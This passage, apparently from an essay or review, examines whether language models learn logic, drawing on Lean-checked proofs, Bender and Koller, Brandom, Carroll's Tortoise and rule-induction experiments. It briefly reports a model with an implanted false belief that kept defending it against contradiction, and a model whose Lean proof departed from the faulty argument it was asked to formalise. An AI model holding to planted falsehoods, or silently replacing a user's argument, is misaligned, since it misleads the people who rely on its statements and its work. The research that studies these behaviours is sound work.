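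The same release shows that written proofs from these models are usually but not always sound. The model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372, of which 63% were complete solutions. Only 42% came with a complete Lean proof at first, so OpenAI published many of the others based on the written argument. Within four days, it had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. These 17 are about one in 22 of the results, and a longer inspection could find more problems. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in advanced mathematics.

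### When the Lean proof differs from the written one

The case for learned rules is weaker if the Lean version does not follow the written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate the problem with a simple theorem: x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof based on the factorisation

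(x − 1)(x + 1)²

which is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 and the original expression gives 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean's approval confirmed the theorem, but the argument that the user had written was still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found subtler differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. One estimate in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result is weaker because it uses five and a different infinite series. Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the paper is wrong, and the Lean proof of the main theorem is valid either way.

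The same could have happened with local smoothing between 18 and 19 October. If the written proof had small gaps, the model could have used Lean's error messages to find and repair them while translating it. Comparing the two versions line by line would show how much of the original argument was already valid. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, observes that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis avoids this problem because Alpöge published no written version. This also means that the Lean code can't be compared with a written proof.

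Even a flawless written proof would not show that the model learned its logic from consistent text, because developers also train models with automatic checkers. These proofs also do not conflict with the reversal curse, because a model that can recall a theorem can write it out and then use it like a premise in a prompt.

### Research without a checker

Most other research has nothing like Lean to check its results. Marcus argues that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis depended heavily on Lean and on Mathlib, which hundreds of people built over several years, and that formal checking is difficult outside mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, also suggests that such ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a model could solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

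Open-ended research tests judgment about which question to answer. A proof either establishes a given conjecture or fails, but a research report has no fixed statement to establish. Two reports can both follow from the same data when only one answers the question that matters, and the rules of inference do not determine which one does. The proofs are therefore weak evidence that a system has good judgment, and a report that answered the wrong question would be weak evidence that it had not learned logic.

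## What the evidence says about reasoning

A language model can write a valid proof about prime numbers, but people disagree about whether it could understand one. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) gave the best-known argument that a model trained only to predict text cannot learn what words mean. If they are right, such a model might still learn which sentences follow from which without knowing what any of them is about.

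### Learning meaning from form

Bender and Koller define form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between expressions and the intentions a speaker can use them to convey. Understanding an expression means working out the intention behind it. A corpus of any size contains the expressions but not the intentions.

They illustrate this with two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns to predict one speaker's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander describes a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only offer something like "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear is chasing her and she needs to make a weapon from sticks, it can't help.

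Bender and Koller argue that, without learning meaning, the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies to keep responding sensibly, because people always find new things to say. This overlooks the possibility that it could learn a rule. Zhu and colleagues' small models completed sentences about people who were absent from their training text. Even if the models used a crude rule for copying names, they did not need a separate memory for each new person.

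Entailment is also a relation between sentences, so a model could learn it without connecting either sentence to the world. Merrill and colleagues found partial support for Zellig Harris's view that text carries information about such relations. But they note that the entailment theorem doesn't show that text can teach meaning unless judging entailment is all there is to meaning, which Bender and Koller would deny. The octopus in their thought experiment might know that "This is a coconut" entails "This is a fruit" and still be unable to pick out a coconut.

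In another of their examples, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub and then has to run a program. They argue that it can't, because the code doesn't show what the programs do when they run. They accept that some code includes tests that state the right output for a given input, but they think a learner would need help from its developers to interpret these tests. Reinforcement learning provides such help when a checker runs the model's code and rewards the right output, so their argument is strongest for base models, which haven't had this training.

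### Meaning as mastery of inference

The philosopher Robert Brandom bases his account of meaning on inference instead of reference to the world. In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, he considers a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" when it sees something red. The parrot has the connection to the world that the octopus lacks. But it doesn't treat "That's red" as following from "That's scarlet", or as ruling out "That's green", so Brandom denies that it has the concept of red. In his view, grasping a concept means being able to tell, in practice, what follows from applying it and what applying it follows from.

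On this view, a sentence and its rephrasing have the same conceptual content because, given the same other premises, the same conclusions follow from both. The logician Gottlob Frege made this point in 1879 with a sentence about the Greek victory over the Persians at Plataea, which he compared with its counterpart in the passive voice. Under this definition, a model with the reversal curse has not fully learned the content of its training sentences.

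Brandom also distinguishes inferences that depend on the content of particular words from those that depend on logical form. The inference from "Pittsburgh is west of Princeton" to "Princeton is east of Pittsburgh" is good because of what "west" and "east" mean. Brandom, following Wilfrid Sellars, calls this a material inference. The rule connecting mothers and children is also material. An inference is good because of its logical form if it stays good whatever we substitute for its non-logical words.

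A model could therefore learn logic by first learning many separate material inferences and then learning what they have in common. Qwen3-235B seems to be at an intermediate stage, because its success on LogicTree depended on both the logical form and the wording. GPT-5 seems to be further along, because its verdicts on syllogisms did not depend on the subject.

Sellars also listed the sceptical possibility that apparent material inferences are only "activated associations which mimic inference". The parrot example suggests testing for this by checking whether a model treats incompatible statements as incompatible. After training on implications alone, Llama 2 7B respected nearly all of them but gave most statements the same answer as their negations. It had learned only some of the inferences that belong to a concept. Brandom requires mastery of only "some" of these inferences, so his account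 allows for partial understanding, but he doesn't say how much is enough.

Brandom also adds a social requirement. Someone who makes a claim takes on a commitment, and others can ask for reasons and hold the speaker to what follows from the claim. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that language models contribute to conversation without taking part in this practice. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, are more favourable to the models. They argue that Brandom's approach suits language models because it doesn't require us to decide whether a model has intentions. They also find a source of norms in the human ratings that developers use to train assistants, though base models have no such training.

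A model's behaviour can be evidence that it lacks commitments, though a benchmark score cannot show whether it has them. Someone committed to a claim should also act on it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, some models named the right capital when asked but then made decisions in a game as if that answer were wrong.

### Writing a rule down and using it

Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), imagined an argument about three statements:

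- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept C, the claim that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles now needs D, the claim that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. After a thousand and one steps, the Tortoise still hasn't accepted Z.

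Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in an introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, report that the dialogue received no response in Carroll's lifetime, but philosophers now consider it a classic. Many of them draw the lesson that a rule of inference is not another premise. Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles* quotes the philosopher Peter Winch, who wrote that learning to infer "is learning to do something". The same page mentions a 1999 review that judged that all earlier attempts to explain the paradox had failed, so the lesson is open to dispute.

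Lean shows the difference between stating a rule and applying it. In `rule Ana Ben fact`, `rule` names a proved statement about mothers and children, much like Carroll's C, and the kernel applies it to `fact`. If the kernel could not apply rules, adding more statements to Mathlib would not enable it to.

For a language model, the sentence "if x is the mother of y, then y is the child of x" is likewise more text to predict. The model can use it for inference only if some part of the network applies it. The circuit in Gemma 2 9B applies rules in a prompt by finding the relevant rule and then the fact that satisfies it.

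The reversal curse differs from the Tortoise's problem. The Tortoise has every premise in the notebook but won't draw the conclusion. GPT-3 could reverse a statement in its prompt, but when the fact appeared only in its training data, it had no written premise to work from.

In Coda-Forno and colleagues' artificial language, 99% of the facts appeared in both directions, yet a model given ordinary training still could not reverse the rest. If the model had lacked only the rule for reversing facts, more demonstrations should have helped, so the difficulty seems to lie in recalling the fact.

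### What follows and what to believe

Gilbert Harman made a related point in *Change in View* (1986), arguing that logic is not a theory of how to reason. Logic describes which statements follow from which, whereas reasoning changes what someone believes and can do so in more than one way. Suppose Ben believes that the shop opens every Monday and that today is Monday. It follows that the shop opens today. If he then finds it shut all day, his beliefs can't all be true, but logic doesn't determine whether he is wrong about the shop or the date.

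Deductive Closure Training has to make the same kind of choice. It uses the model's probabilities to reject "Whales are fish" instead of "Whales are mammals". Slocum and colleagues' model made a worse choice when it kept asserting a false baking temperature after another model had pointed out the contradictions. That could be bad reasoning without being illogical, because a false claim can be kept consistent by rejecting everything that conflicts with it.

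Harman also thought that people should not clutter their minds with trivial consequences of what they believe. This weakens the complaint that language models don't store everything that follows logically from their training text, since people don't do this with their beliefs either, and shouldn't want to. But it doesn't excuse the reversal curse. Someone who knows that Tereshkova was the first woman in space need not have thought about the fact in reverse, but should be able to answer when asked who the first woman in space was.

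### Whether logic has to be built in

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that ordinary neural networks lack the structure that logical thought requires, and other researchers, including Gary Marcus, have since made similar arguments. They claim that thought needs symbols that it can combine and variables that can stand for anything, and that a network that starts without these will not learn them from associations. On this view, a network designed with them merely implements an existing theory. These researchers do not deny that a network can carry out logical operations, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943.

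Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) tested language models on a task from an earlier experiment with people, in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*. The learner sees sets of one to five objects of various sizes, colours and shapes, and has to work out what makes an object "wudsy". After each set, the learner is told which objects were wudsy. Of the 112 rules, 34 needed only words like "and", "or" and "not", as in "blue or small". The other 78 depended on the rest of the set, as in "the only blue object", and logicians express such rules with quantifiers like "all" and "some".

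The table shows accuracy on the last quarter of the objects, when the learner had seen the most evidence. The Bayesian model has the logical operations built in and looks for combinations of them that explain the labels.

| Learner | Rules with "and", "or" and "not" | Rules with quantifiers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| Bayesian model | 99.4% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |
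| Llama 2 70B | 91.6% | 74.0% |

GPT-2 XL, from 2019, scored 72.2% and 66.7% on shorter versions of the task. That suggests a learner can get many labels right without finding the rule, so the high scores on the simpler rules are more impressive. Gemma 7B is especially relevant because the researchers used it as a plain text-completion model, without chat training.

They also asked GPT-4 to state its rule each time. For the simpler rules, its labels agreed with its stated rule 96.3% of the time, which is good evidence that the stated rule reflected how it chose the labels. Its final rule was equivalent to the true one in 44.1% of cases, compared with 82.4% for the Bayesian model. When the true rule was "circle or blue", it gave the correct but roundabout "blue or (yellow or green circle)". It did poorly on rules of the form "one or the other but not both".

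GPT-4 never found an equivalent rule when the original used quantifiers. When the rule was "same color as another object", it listed large circles, medium triangles and small circles that weren't green, which accounted for only 39% of the labels. It seems to have combined descriptions of earlier examples. Loo and colleagues suggest that people may do this too, since nobody expects a word like "wudsy" to depend on the neighbouring objects. But people did learn the same-color rule, while a version of Gemma that the researchers had trained further stayed near chance.

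This further training used people's answers, including their mistakes. Gemma then accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's responses to new lists of objects, more than the best Bayesian models did. When it was trained on the correct answers instead, it became accurate but less like people, and accounted for only 57.6%. Gemma's advantage over the Bayesian models is partly due to its flexibility, because the researchers adjusted about 2% of its parameters, or well over a hundred million numbers.

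Leaving 20 rules out of the training was a better test of what Gemma had learned. Gemma matched people's responses to these rules just as well, apparently because the rules used the same operations as the other 92. Training hardly helped with two further rules, about objects of the majority or minority colour, which used new operations.

The results count against the claim that "and", "or" and "not" must be built in, but leave the question open for quantifiers. They also cannot show that a model's "or" is the logician's "or", since something slightly different could produce the same labels. Text contains many uses of these words, so a model could have learned them from people's arguments rather than from the consistency of the facts described.

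### Usual properties and essential ones

The psychologist Sandeep Prasada and colleagues have made a similar claim about a distinction that is close to logic. "Airplanes have wings" and "Airplanes have passengers" have the same form and are both generally true, but only the wings are part of what it is to be an airplane. Prasada and colleagues have argued that people cannot learn this difference from associations.

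*Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction* (Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2026) reports ratings of 208 such statements by 84 people, on a scale from −3 (completely false) to 3 (completely true). "Airplanes have wings" scored 2.9, and 2.6 when the sentence began with "Because they are airplanes". The same change lowered the score for passengers from 1.8 to 0.6. People still made the distinction after the researchers controlled statistically for how common each property is.

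Six older models, including BERT and GPT-2, mostly did not distinguish essential properties from other properties. The researchers measured how similar each model's representation of a thing, such as "airplanes", was to its representation of a property, such as "have wings". The similarity was higher for essential properties, but nearly all of the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for how common the properties are. They also gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same rating task that people had done. GPT-3.5 barely made the distinction, while GPT-4 made it clearly.

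The older models were tested differently, so we can't compare them directly with the newer ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had the same test, which makes the improvement between them more convincing. Hu and colleagues conclude that a system can learn the distinction from language alone. That goes a little too far, because OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 to answer questions, and GPT-4's training text may have included psychologists' discussions of the distinction. But GPT-4's success counts against the view that a network has to have the distinction from the start.

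### Errors by a model that may not be trying

Many of the logical failures that researchers report come from base models. Chan and colleagues argue that these errors may not show a lack of reasoning ability, because a base model is not trained to answer correctly. They give the example of a program trained to classify tumours. Even if it were bad at guessing patients' sex, a similar program trained to guess sex might do it well. A base model given a multiple-choice question might continue with a wrong answer and an explanation of the mistake, as a textbook would.

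Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models 7,600 unfinished arguments such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," where the valid conclusion is that Sam made dinner. They then changed the second sentence to "Sam made dinner", from which it does not follow that Ann had lunch. Most of the models completed both versions with whichever half of the first sentence the second had not repeated. The researchers take this as evidence that base models are indifferent to validity.

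Another explanation is that the prompt leaves few other plausible continuations. Someone who has written "Sam made dinner. Therefore," is about to draw a conclusion, and the most likely one is that Ann had lunch. A model could still predict that conclusion even if it recognised the fallacy. The experiment therefore supports their warning about interpreting errors better than it supports their claim of indifference.

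In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe the "redescription fallacy", the mistake of assuming that because training rewards a model for predicting tokens, that is all it does. Chan and colleagues call valid conclusions "incidental" to a base model's objective. But if knowing which conclusions follow helps a model predict text, as the hypothesis of learned logic holds, the ability is useful for that objective even though nobody trained the model for it directly.

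Researchers can reduce the problem by using prompts in which a good prediction is also a correct answer. Loo and colleagues' prompts contained many correctly labelled objects, so the most likely next label was the correct one. Chan and colleagues warn that a model given examples may only copy their format, but copying the format alone would not have produced Gemma's 96.9%.

The objection also does little to explain the reversal curse. Berglund and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to names, as well as the answers it gave, and the correct name was no more likely than a random one. Even a model that only produced plausible continuations of the text should have given the correct name a higher probability.

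Chan and colleagues recommend testing models that developers have trained to follow instructions. That makes sense for finding out what a model can do, but it can't show how much logic the model learned from text, because the later instruction training may have taught it some.

### The comparison with people

People also learn from examples, and a conclusion's plausibility affects their judgment of whether it follows. Some psychologists think that everyday reasoning doesn't use formal logic at all, while others think that people have the logical ability but that limited memory, or the way they interpret a question, interferes with it. Whichever view is right, a few content effects are not enough to show that a language model has no logical ability, since by that standard most people would have none either.

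The comparison between language models and children has limits. Millière and Buckner point out that language models train on far more words than any child hears. The models also learn from written text and code instead of speech. Children seem to need other people to learn a language. Bender and Koller cite a finding that Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Even if a model extracts a rule from trillions of words, a child may have to acquire that rule in some other way, or may already have it.

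People and language models also fail differently. People find it easier to recall things, such as the alphabet, in the order they learned them. But unlike GPT-3, most people who had read 30 descriptions of Daphne Barrington and her film would recognise her name when asked who directed it.

Newer models can make fewer reasoning errors than people. GPT-5 made none on Zang and colleagues' syllogisms, whereas people often accept invalid syllogisms when the conclusions are believable.
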